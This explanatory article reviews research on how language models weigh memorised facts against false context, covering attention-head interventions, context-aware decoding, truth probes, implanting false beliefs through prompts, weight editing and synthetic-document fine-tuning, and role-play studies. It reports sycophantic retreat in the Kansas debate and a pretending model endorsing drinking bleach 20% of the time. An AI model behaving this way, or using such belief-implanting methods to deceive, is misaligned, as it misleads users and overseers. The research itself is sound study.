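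The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the model kept the memorized capital. Models were also less likely to adopt a false capital from the context if it was a common city, such as Beijing, than if it was a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Yu and colleagues don't explain this, but often seeing Beijing described as the capital of China may make a model less likely to name it as the capital of Poland. Larger models kept the memorized answer more often, and as model size increased, this happened first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

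As with PopQA, part of this effect may come from facts the models never learned. That matters less here, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that models with at least 1.4 billion weights could name at least 85% of capitals when there was no conflict.

When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test, the effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that Qwen3's training text, reportedly 36 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, may have been large enough for the models to learn even rare countries well. Their word counts, from a general collection of texts, may also not match what Qwen3 was trained on. Their own results point to a simpler explanation, that there was almost no resistance for frequency to explain. With the standard wording of the question, the two models kept the memorized capital in 0.0% and 2.1% of cases.

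Repeating the false sentence once made every Pythia model give the false city 85% to 97% of the time. Changing it to "The capital of Poland is not London" had little effect on the smallest model but lowered the rate for the largest by 42 percentage points. Small models therefore seem to respond mostly to the word "London", while larger ones also take some account of the sentence's meaning.

### Turning a head up or down

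Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head adds directly to the logit of each city. Suppose that one head adds 2.0 to Warsaw and 0.5 to London, which favours Warsaw by 1.5. If a researcher multiplies the head's output by −0.7, it adds −1.4 to Warsaw and −0.35 to London, which favours London by 1.05. (These numbers are invented.)

Yu and colleagues made this calculation for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the context. They used the term "memory heads" for those that consistently favoured the memorised city and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the supplied city. They then multiplied the output of the strongest head of each kind by different factors.

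The best result came from a memory head in layer 15, with a factor of −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of replies with the false city rose from 26% to 86% (the abstract gives 88%), and the share with the memorized city fell from 43% to 4%. The link with training frequency also disappeared, which suggests that frequent mentions in training make a model less likely to follow the context by strengthening what such heads retrieve. A single intervention can't rule out other mechanisms, though.

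A negative factor reverses a head's output, so the result overstates the head's usual importance. Shifting the model toward memorized answers was also much harder, as amplifying the same head raised their share only to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head raised the share of false cities by 12 percentage points, but mostly for uncommon countries and cities.

The memory head also seems to specialize in geography. Yu and colleagues found that many of the words its weights promote most strongly are place names. When they applied the same factor to the head on statements such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google", both the memorized and the supplied answers became less common, and invalid answers increased. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and context, and it doesn't separate true statements from false ones, as a truth probe is meant to do.

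Jin and colleagues selected groups of heads instead. To measure how much a head contributed to the supplied answer, they ran the model on the normal prompt and on a version with a placeholder in place of the false city. They then reran the normal prompt, replacing only that head's output with its output from the placeholder run, and measured how far the balance shifted between the supplied and memorised answers. They ranked all the heads by this measure and pruned those that worked against the answer they wanted, by setting their outputs to zero.

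The researchers tested this on eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer without the false sentence. On the capitals test, pruning context heads raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning memory heads raised the average context-following rate from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions were less reliable on these older models. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory reduced its share of memorized answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

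Jin and colleagues selected heads using questions about capitals, and the same heads also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents. They took this as a sign that the heads were universal, but all of these subjects are geographical, so a memory head that specializes in geography could produce the same result. They also warn that pruned heads may have other functions, and they did not test what other abilities the models lost.

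### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) questioned whether a head has a fixed role. They tested both one-sentence conflicts, as in earlier studies, and fluent false paragraphs of the kind introduced in 2023. They ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. By the earlier definition, the top four were memory heads. They then removed the same heads when the false claim came in a paragraph.

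| Head (layer, number) | Change in the false answer's probability, one sentence | Change, fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads made the false answer less likely after a paragraph of supporting text, so Li and colleagues conclude that these heads had become context heads. The prompt changed fairly little, since the question and the false claim stayed the same and only the supporting text grew.

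They offer a mathematical account of how one head could do both jobs. They consider a network with two layers and one head per layer that has learned two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Their proof shows that the second head can learn both tasks at once. When a prompt calls for both, the network gives the memorized answer if

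exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and copies from the context otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored fact. Suppose C₁ is 2, C₃ is 1, C₂ is 1 and C₄ is 2. The left side is 7.4 and the right side 5.4, so the network copies. If more training examples of the fact raise C₄ to 3, the right side becomes 8.2 and the network gives the memorized answer. Li and colleagues note that this agrees with the effect of training frequency. Real models have hundreds of heads, so the account shows that shared roles are possible, and the Gemma results are the evidence that they occur.

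Shared roles also make it harder to combine interventions. After a false paragraph, Gemma gave the memorized capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one component whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so the later heads may behave differently than they did when the researchers measured them.

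Their remedy runs the model twice. They first use only four examples to find heads that, when amplified or reversed, push the model towards the desired answer under every kind of conflict, and they keep about five of them. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally while the software saves those heads' outputs. In the second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. Since the corrections come from an unaltered run, a change in an early layer can't distort them. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer from memory after a fluent but false paragraph, averaged over six subjects, such as capitals, athletes and company founders.

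| Model | Unchanged | Told to use memory | Pruned, as in Jin and colleagues | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.2% | 10.5% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 19.8% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |

Li and colleagues selected heads using only data on capitals and report that these worked across unrelated subjects. The pruned heads carried over to official languages but not to company headquarters, which fits with them specializing in geography. The two-run method can also make a model favour the context, but someone has to choose the direction. A setting that protects a model from a false paragraph would presumably also make it ignore a true correction.

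Some of what looks like following a passage is an effect of mere exposure to its words. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token in the context gains a higher logit, even a random word placed before an unrelated question. Such words started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. The increase was larger when the context was a false statement, so meaning matters as well.

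For questions about capitals, an automatic search traced most of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B to 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. When the researchers gave the model the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and asked for the capital of Nigeria, Berlin and Moscow ranked second and fourth among its possible next words. With the 36 heads switched off, Berlin and Moscow fell to 53rd and 68th. The search found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, ranging from 30 heads for official languages to 110 for product makers. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a fixed division into memory and context heads. But the search looked for the smallest set that worked for each kind of fact, and the sets partly overlapped, so some heads may still have a more general role.

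### Feed-forward layers and conflicts about pictures

The facts that attention heads retrieve come largely from feed-forward layers, so the heads are only part of the mechanism. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared answers from Llama 3 8B that contradicted an accurate passage with answers that agreed with one. Feed-forward layers 20 to 29 were more active for the contradicting answers, and damping them made those answers less likely. They labelled answers by whether the model's usual closed-book answer contradicted the passage, so the extra activity may partly reflect wrong memories. Their full method also fine-tunes the model to prefer the passage, so its gains can't all come from the damping.

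In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that a passage can affect recall before the final token collects an answer. They tested seven open models that accept images. Each prompt contained a false written statement about a famous person, building or artwork, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model recognized the subject and knew the fact.

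Models gave the memorised answer more often when the question showed a picture of the subject instead of naming it. The gap was largest in Gemma 3 12B, which gave the memorised country for a building 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a photograph. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rates were 35% with a name and 56% with a picture, while Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap. For some facts, such as birth years, most models showed little difference.

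Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. When the question contains a name, early attention heads connect it with the false statement, which weakens feed-forward recall. A picture takes more layers to recognise, and by then the recall has already happened. To test this, they stopped the name from attending to the false statement. Models then gave the memorised answer much more often, mostly because feed-forward recall had returned. The same change had little effect with pictures. In a second test, they took the picture's vectors from a late layer, after the network had recognised the subject, and inserted them into the first layer. The rate of memorised answers fell to nearly the level for names.

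Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably close the gap. It cut memorised answers by about 29 points for both names and pictures in Ministral 3 8B, but raised them by 11 points for names in Gemma 3 12B.

### Context-aware decoding

A simpler method leaves the heads alone and changes only the final scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call it context-aware decoding. The software runs the model with and without the context before each new token, and combines the logits:

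adjusted logit = (1 + a) · logit with context − a · logit without context

The number a sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves normally, and higher values amplify whatever the context changed. Suppose that only Warsaw and London are possible answers and a is 0.5. (The logits are again invented.)

| | Warsaw | London | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the false sentence | 5 | 1 | 2% |
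| Logit with it | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Adjusted logit | 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.0 | 62% |

The false sentence makes London more likely, but Warsaw remains the answer until the adjustment makes London more likely than Warsaw. In this example, any value of a above one third changes the answer from Warsaw to London.

The method needs no further training. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 14.3% on measures of factual accuracy when a Llama model summarized documents, and large improvements on tests where the model had to follow a context that contradicted its memory. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the method raised the rate at which models followed the context on questions about capitals from 40.8% to 65.6% for GPT-2 XL and from 53.7% to 95.5% for Llama 2 7B. Pruning memory heads did slightly better (68.9% and 97.4%). A plain instruction to use the context did best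 of the three in GPT-2 XL, at 87.5%, and about as well as the others in Llama 2 7B, at 96.6%.

However, the formula strengthens false context as readily as true context. In the example, it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but if the passage named the new head of Amazon Web Services, the same arithmetic would correct an outdated answer. The formula would also amplify the boost that Niu and colleagues found for words that merely appear in the context. It can reduce accuracy even when the passage is the right source. In tests by Li and colleagues, it lowered Gemma's accuracy on a set of history of science questions from 29.9% to 16.9%. Researchers are still working on versions with fewer side effects, such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026).

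### The models behind these findings

| Study | Models whose internals the researchers examined or altered |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B, GPT-2 XL |
| Jin and colleagues | Eight models, 1.3 to 13 billion weights |
| Li and colleagues | Six models, 1.6 to 8 billion weights |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | 31 models, up to 32 billion weights |
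| Paraselli and colleagues | Smaller models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Ministral 3 families |

All of these models are open-weight, and most are small and several generations old. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude or GPT models, because altering heads requires the weights and context-aware decoding requires the full set of logits. The companies could run such tests themselves.

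It is therefore unknown whether the largest models have heads with recognizable roles, or whether those roles change as they do in Gemma. The results so far can't simply be extrapolated by size. Larger models generally kept the memorized answer more often in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, but post-training lowered the rate by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that popularity still affects frontier models, but a behavioural test can't show whether the cause is the same.

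Most of these experiments also ask for a short answer straight after the question, so the competition takes place at or near one final token. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, and each sentence becomes context for the next. A model that has written "Warsaw is the capital, but the prompt states London" can copy either answer from its context, so the heads that retrieve facts from memory may matter less by the time it answers.

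## Cakes at 450°F: does a false fact in the prompt become a belief?

Bakers usually bake cakes at about 350°F (177°C). Suppose a system prompt tells a model that professionals use 450°F (232°C), and a user then asks for a recipe. A model that writes 450°F may be following the prompt as it would follow an instruction to write in French, without believing the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how far a model goes beyond this kind of obedience. They gave a model false facts, including this one, by three methods and tested how closely it treated them like facts learned in training.

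They call this closeness "belief depth." The term allows for degrees and leaves open whether a program can have beliefs in the human sense. A model deeply believes a fact if the fact behaves like genuine knowledge on three tests.

| Test | What it asks | With the cake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Does the model use the fact in related work? | The model writes code for a smart oven |
| Robustness | Does the model keep the fact under scrutiny or challenge? | A second model argues that 450°F can't be right |
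| Internal representation | Does the network process the fact as it does true statements? | A classifier reads the activations for "450°F" and "350°F" |

### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers sorted 24 false facts into four classes, according to how strongly a model's existing knowledge would resist them.

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
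| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are 3 or 4 | Plausible until one looks closely |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts a recent event in the training text |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training text contradicts it |

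The cake claim is in the egregious class. In the full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The claim illustrates the tests well, but it does worse on them than a typical fact because egregious facts were the hardest to implant by any method.

Each fact came with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including supporting research and consequences. The researchers used three methods to implant the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta.

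- **Prompting.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a test in which the model reads the true account and the false one and decides which is more likely.
- **Weight editing.** A program called AlphaEdit makes small, targeted changes to the weights so that "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" leads to 450°F.
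- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A model writes thousands of textbook passages, news articles and papers that all assume the fact is true, and the researchers then train Llama on them. They used 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate.

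Choosing the best of 20 prompts made the test of prompting fair. The researchers also tried pasting the universe context into the system prompt, and adding 20 invented exchanges to it. Eight of the exchanges repeated the false fact, and 12 gave true answers on other subjects. In the paper's ranking, the chosen prompt came first, the invented exchanges second and the plain paste last.

### Using the fact in other work

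The first of the three generality tests gave the model a practical task, such as writing the oven code or a web page with a sample recipe. The second asked about a consequence of the fact without mentioning it, such as which heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses. For example, to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers dropped replies it found ambiguous.

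Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false facts at high rates, though they used egregious ones less often on the practical tasks. Weight editing mostly failed. The paper presents these rates in charts and describes them in words, so most comparisons lack exact figures.

The two successful methods, prompting and fine-tuning, can produce very similar replies. One subtle false fact is a theory that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, supposedly discovered in 2018 by a Dr. Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a master's programme in finance should require more psychology, the prompted and fine-tuned models both recommended it in nearly the same words, citing Marconi, brain scans and an analysis of 14 million trades. The edited model weighed both sides and mentioned neither Marconi nor the evidence.

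The Fermi estimates differed more. A user asked how much tuition graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance earn in the northeastern United States.

| Model | Programmes | Students in each | Final estimate | Mentions the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 68 | $66 million | Yes |
| Prompted | 23 | 20 | $23 million | Yes |
| Edited | 17 | 25 | $23.4 million | No |

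The prompted model cited the theory as a reason for growing demand, but its total was almost the same as the total from the model that ignored the theory. One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a reply can repeat a false fact that has little effect on its result. The judge's instructions would allow such a reply to count as belief.

The judge also didn't receive the system prompt, so it couldn't distinguish details copied from the prompt from those recalled from the weights. It received the two accounts, the question and the reply, and for the causal questions and Fermi estimates the researchers also told it which account was false. Its instructions don't mention replies that credit the prompt, although *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that an unmodified model that goes along with a prompted fact almost always names the prompt as its source.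 A high generality score therefore shows that a prompted model can apply a text to new problems, which it could do without believing the text.

### Challenging the model

For the robustness tests, the researchers first asked an open question about the fact and then added one of three challenges.

1. A system prompt announced, "You were just finetuned on something false", and told the model to answer from common sense and from what it actually believed.
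2. A user showed the model a text that repeated the false fact, said that another model had written it, and asked what was false in it.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact in a conversation of four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Fine-tuned models mostly kept the false facts, and in the debates they often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context. They held the egregious facts less firmly. The model that had learned the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prompted models gave up the false facts much more often under all three challenges.

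More reasoning made little difference to fine-tuned models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, on six of the facts and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In one reply about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Across the six facts, the model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

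In the Kansas example, the prompted model twice went back to what it had learned in training. In the false account, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, but in reality 59% of voters rejected it. When the system prompt warned of false fine-tuning, the model answered that voters had defeated the amendment. When asked to criticise the text, it gave the correct 59%.

In the debate, the model defended the amendment's passage against the first objection. After the second, it wrote that it had re-read "the original text", apparently meaning its prompt, and that parts of the story didn't add up, but it still maintained that the amendment had passed. After the third, it apologised and called its narrative problematic, but never told the user that the amendment had failed. This looks more like sycophancy towards an insistent critic than like a model recovering its own knowledge. A score that counts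 only whether the model still holds the false fact would not distinguish the two.

### How a truth probe works

Training or instructions can make a model act as if a claim were true, so the third test examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate true statements from false ones using only those activations. The researchers built the probe in four steps.

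1. They took descriptions of real things from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts them into 14 categories. One entry describes the Colombian airline Líneas Aéreas La Urraca. Each question offers two categories, and the reply is either the right one (Company) or a wrong one (Artist, for instance). A right reply makes a true statement and a wrong reply a false one.
2. They ran the model on 200 such items and saved the activations at the last token of each, taken from layer 35.
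3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant to get a score z, and converts z into a probability that the statement is true, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
4. They applied the finished probe to questions about the implanted facts. A question that offers 350°F and 450°F gives two statements, one for each answer.

An invented example with only two activations shows the arithmetic. The weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −1.

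| Statement | System prompt | Activations | Score z | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F | None | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 450°F | None | 0.5 and 1.0 | −1.25 | 22% |
| 350°F | Claims 450°F | 0.6 and 0.9 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 450°F | Claims 450°F | 1.8 and 0.4 | 1.3 | 79% |

The researchers counted a question in favour of the implanted fact only if the probe reversed both labels, marking 450°F true and 350°F false. By this measure, prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning, except on the most egregious false facts. With a convincing system prompt, the model's activations for the false statement resembled those for true statements, and its activations for the correct statement resembled those for false ones.

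That result is surprising if prompted models are only going along with a text, but the probe may not be measuring what its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a game. A system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In one model that always lied to rivals, such a probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards (0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true value could still be read from the model.

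The standard probe of Slocum and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In its training questions, the true answer is also the answer that a helpful model should give. A system prompt about cakes makes these answers differ, and a probe that tracks the expected answer would label 450°F true in any model that was following the prompt. Jayabahu's game didn't involve implanted facts, so it shows only that the probe could be tracking the expected answer.

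Other work gives more reasons to interpret truth probes carefully. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context to a statement changed the direction and size of the pattern that separates true from false, by amounts that varied with the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements could differ in direction from probes trained when the model was told to judge whether a statement was correct. Truth probes may also track how coherent or likely a statement is, a limitation that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges for its own probes.

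In their appendices, Slocum and colleagues applied the probe to ordinary chat replies instead of multiple-choice questions, and the prompted and fine-tuned models showed only moderate agreement with the false facts. The unmodified model also scored high there, so the probe probably works less well on that format. In another test, a system prompt warning of false fine-tuning lowered the probe's readings more for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. The warning didn't change the prompted model's weights, so its internal "true" label for a prompted fact depends on what else the prompt contains, as one would expect if the probe follows the answer that the prompt favours.

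### A stricter probe

The researchers' adversarial probe searches for any linear pattern in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 ordinary facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Because some implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact was implanted. This resembles Jayabahu's remedy, since the training examples now include cases where the implanted answer and the true answer differ.

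The adversarial probe identified most of the false facts as false, whichever method had implanted them. It missed only fine-tuned facts from the two most plausible classes: all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The probe caught more of the pre-cutoff events when the researchers left the implanted true facts out of its training set, but it could then also use traces that the synthetic documents had left in the model.

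The standard probe and the adversarial probe give conflicting results on prompted facts. Slocum and colleagues rely on the adversarial one when they write that prompted beliefs have internal representations distinct from genuine knowledge and that the model "knows" the statements are false. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that a model may represent a false fact differently from a true one without disbelieving it. When they broke the adversarial probe's direction down into more interpretable features, they found one that responds to known falsehoods, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada. Others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to words for what is normal. Those that respond to words for what is normal may come from the synthetic documents, which often describe the implanted fact as surprising.

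The adversarial result shows at least that the network keeps some information that distinguishes prompted falsehoods from truths. This is unsurprising, since a prompt doesn't change the weights, which still encode 350°F. The result doesn't show whether the model uses that information while it writes a recipe for 450°F.

### Whether giving way shows disbelief

Slocum and colleagues write in the summary published with their paper that prompted models' failure under pressure suggests that prompting "does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs". One difficulty with this inference is that the first challenge was untrue of the prompted models, because nobody had fine-tuned them on anything false. The warning may also have helped them more than it helped the fine-tuned models. A prompted model told that it was taught something false can find an odd claim about cakes in its context, whereas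 a fine-tuned model has no such text to inspect. When the researchers asked fine-tuned models directly which false fact they had recently learned, the models could seldom identify it, at least after the measures that kept the fact out of unrelated conversations.

The untrue warning can't explain the whole drop, though. The researchers tried three levels of scrutiny: the first only told the model to examine its knowledge critically before answering, the second added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and the third added the claim about fine-tuning. Even the first level substantially lowered the prompted models' scores, but it barely affected the fine-tuned models.

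A second difficulty would remain even if every challenge were accurate, because someone can believe a claim and still drop it when challenged. A traveller who reads on a station board that a train leaves from platform 4 will walk there, and will turn back if a guard says the board is broken. Turning back doesn't show that the traveller was only pretending to believe the board. Someone whose only evidence for a claim is one piece of text should give up the claim when that text comes into doubt.

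Suppose that both models weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. The prompted model's weights put 2% on 450°F, and those of the fine-tuned model put 98% on it. The persuasive prompt is 100 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A critic's arguments are 10 times as likely if the claim is false. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
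| Odds of 450°F from the weights | 1 to 49 (2%) | 49 to 1 (98%) |
| After the system prompt | 100 to 49 (67%) | No such prompt |
| After the critic's arguments | 10 to 49 (17%) | 4.9 to 1 (83%) |

The critic's argument lowers both models' odds by the same factor, but only the prompted model changes its answer. Before the argument, that model assigned 450°F a probability above one half, which is a belief by most standards, though a weak one. On this account, whether a model changes its answer shows how much other support the claim has.

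The study's appendix partly supports this objection. When a web search tool returned the true account, the fine-tuned models agreed with the false facts substantially less. When the tool returned the false account to the unmodified model, that model moved towards the false fact by a comparable amount for most classes. Slocum and colleagues attribute both shifts to a general sensitivity to authoritative text in the context. Yet if a model that gives up a fact never believed it, the fine-tuned models didn't believe theirs either. In the same experiments, accounts had the most influence when they came from web pages returned by a tool, less when they came from users, and the least when they were in a system prompt. The study's conclusion about prompting therefore concerns system prompts, and false pages from a search engine may have a stronger effect.

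The result from the mildest scrutiny prompt is harder to reconcile with the objection, because that prompt offers no evidence about cakes. A model that had weighed the system prompt against its memory and settled on 450°F should usually reach the same answer when asked to think again, whereas a model that had taken the claim as a premise would drop it once it had to say what it knew. The prompted models behaved more like the second kind. So did the private models that Jeripity Venkata told to answer from their own knowledge, since they almost never repeated the false sentence.

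Still, asking a model to examine its own knowledge also directs it to its weights, and only the fine-tuned model has 450°F stored there. So the robustness test largely detects where a fact is stored, and it would count against anything learned from a prompt, true or false. The debates in the paper covered false facts. A good control would be true facts that the model could know only from its prompt, such as a shop's closing time. If the model dropped those as readily in a four-turn debate, giving way would reveal little about whether it had accepted them.

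The researchers also added the false fact to the system prompt of models already fine-tuned on it. This did not reliably increase agreement with the fact overall, and it significantly reduced agreement for egregious facts. A model may check an absurd statement more carefully when it appears in the prompt than when the model recalls it from training.

### A model told to pretend

A critique on an online forum argued that this kind of test can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the role of a model that does. The critic examined an earlier set of four question types, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. These were multiple-choice questions that included the true answer, multiple-choice questions that left it out, open questions, and questions that asked the model to reason and then choose between the true and false accounts. Slocum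 and colleagues used all of these except the multiple-choice questions without the true answer.

The critic fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar content, when in fact the sugar preserves it. An unmodified copy, told in its system prompt to pretend the claim was true, scored 100% on all four question types. It stayed at or near 100% when the critic added either the warning about false fine-tuning or the true fact to the prompt. Without an instruction to pretend, a prompt with ten examples of answers that followed absurd falsehoods, such as Alexis de Tocqueville having been the first American president, still scored higher than the fine-tuned model on all four question types.

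One reply is that nobody tells a model to pretend in ordinary use, and the critic accepts that the tests may work well when someone asks a normal model a plain question. The concern is that methods for implanting beliefs could succeed by making the model play along. A system prompt that flatly states an implausible fact comes close to telling the model to do that.

Slocum and colleagues gave a model the same instruction to pretend, with the whole universe context instead of a single sentence. It also did well on the open and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Fine-tuned models held up, which they take as evidence that those models aren't simply pretending. In the honey experiment, however, a model told to pretend held up too. That experiment covered only one fact, and small differences in the prompts could explain why the results disagree.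 Even so, passing the scrutiny test is weaker evidence of belief than the paper implies.

Both also tested whether models would keep role-playing when doing so could cause harm. The critic fine-tuned a model on the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, then had users announce that they were about to drink it. A model that was only playing along should break character to prevent harm, while one that really held the belief should encourage them. No version endorsed the plan often, and the pretending model did so most, at 20%. The critic suspected that the fine-tuned model hadn't had enough training to absorb the claim. In a similar test by Slocum and colleagues, where a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model agreed with the false facts much less often than the fine-tuned model did, at least for subtle facts and for events before the cutoff. But complying with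 a harmful request doesn't reliably show belief, because the critic also saw DeepSeek's R1 do so inside a scenario that its own reasoning described as fictional.

The effect of pretending also appeared in fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. They then trained the model on chats instead, with a system prompt that called the account false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer held the false beliefs. They suggest the training had changed a role the model could play but not its usual, truthful character.

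## Playing Darwin: what a model represents as true while it speaks in a role

The tests with cakes and honey couldn't settle whether a model that follows a false prompt believes the claim or is playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black made the role explicit. They had a model speak as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie or another historical figure, and measured how far it came to treat that person's mistakes as true.

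Historical figures suit this purpose better than fictional ones, because nobody can say exactly what Voldemort believes. But we know that educated people in 1882 accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists have since abandoned the idea, and modern language models reliably encode that fact.

### Fifteen characters and four kinds of statement

Ten of the characters were real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist, so the results depended less on the details of any one life. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each main kind, half about the character's own field and half about the general knowledge of the time.

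| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false claim. If the model has taken on Darwin's outlook, it should rate only the aether kind higher, whereas a general shift towards rating falsehoods as true would raise both.

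The researchers induced the characters in four ways.

- **System prompt.** The prompt gave the character's name, date, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge, and told the model never to break character. Darwin's prompt ruled out DNA and any science after 1882, but did not mention the aether.
- **Examples in context.** Up to 32 questions and first-person answers described the character's life without naming the character.
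- **Persona fine-tuning.** The model trained on 300 replies that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- **Character training.** The researchers wrote a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview, and DeepSeek V4 wrote replies that followed it. The model trained to prefer these replies to its own out-of-character ones, and then trained on self-descriptions written as the character.

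The researchers kept the system prompt in place when they tested the models from the last two groups, so those results show the effect of training on top of a prompt.

Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B, as in the main cake experiments. To check that it had taken on the character, the researchers asked it five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, five times each. It answered as the character every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. A judge also rated how well its replies to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fitted the character. The average score was 59 out of 100 with the prompt, 87 after persona fine-tuning and 5 with neither. With 32 examples in context, the model answered as the character only 50.4% of the time. The rate was 80% to 100% for some famous people and 0% for some obscure ones.

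### Whether Darwin stands by the aether

Two further tests, adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, measured the model's commitment to the character's false beliefs. In the first, the researchers wrote one of these beliefs into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the belief in the first test and reasoned from it in the second.

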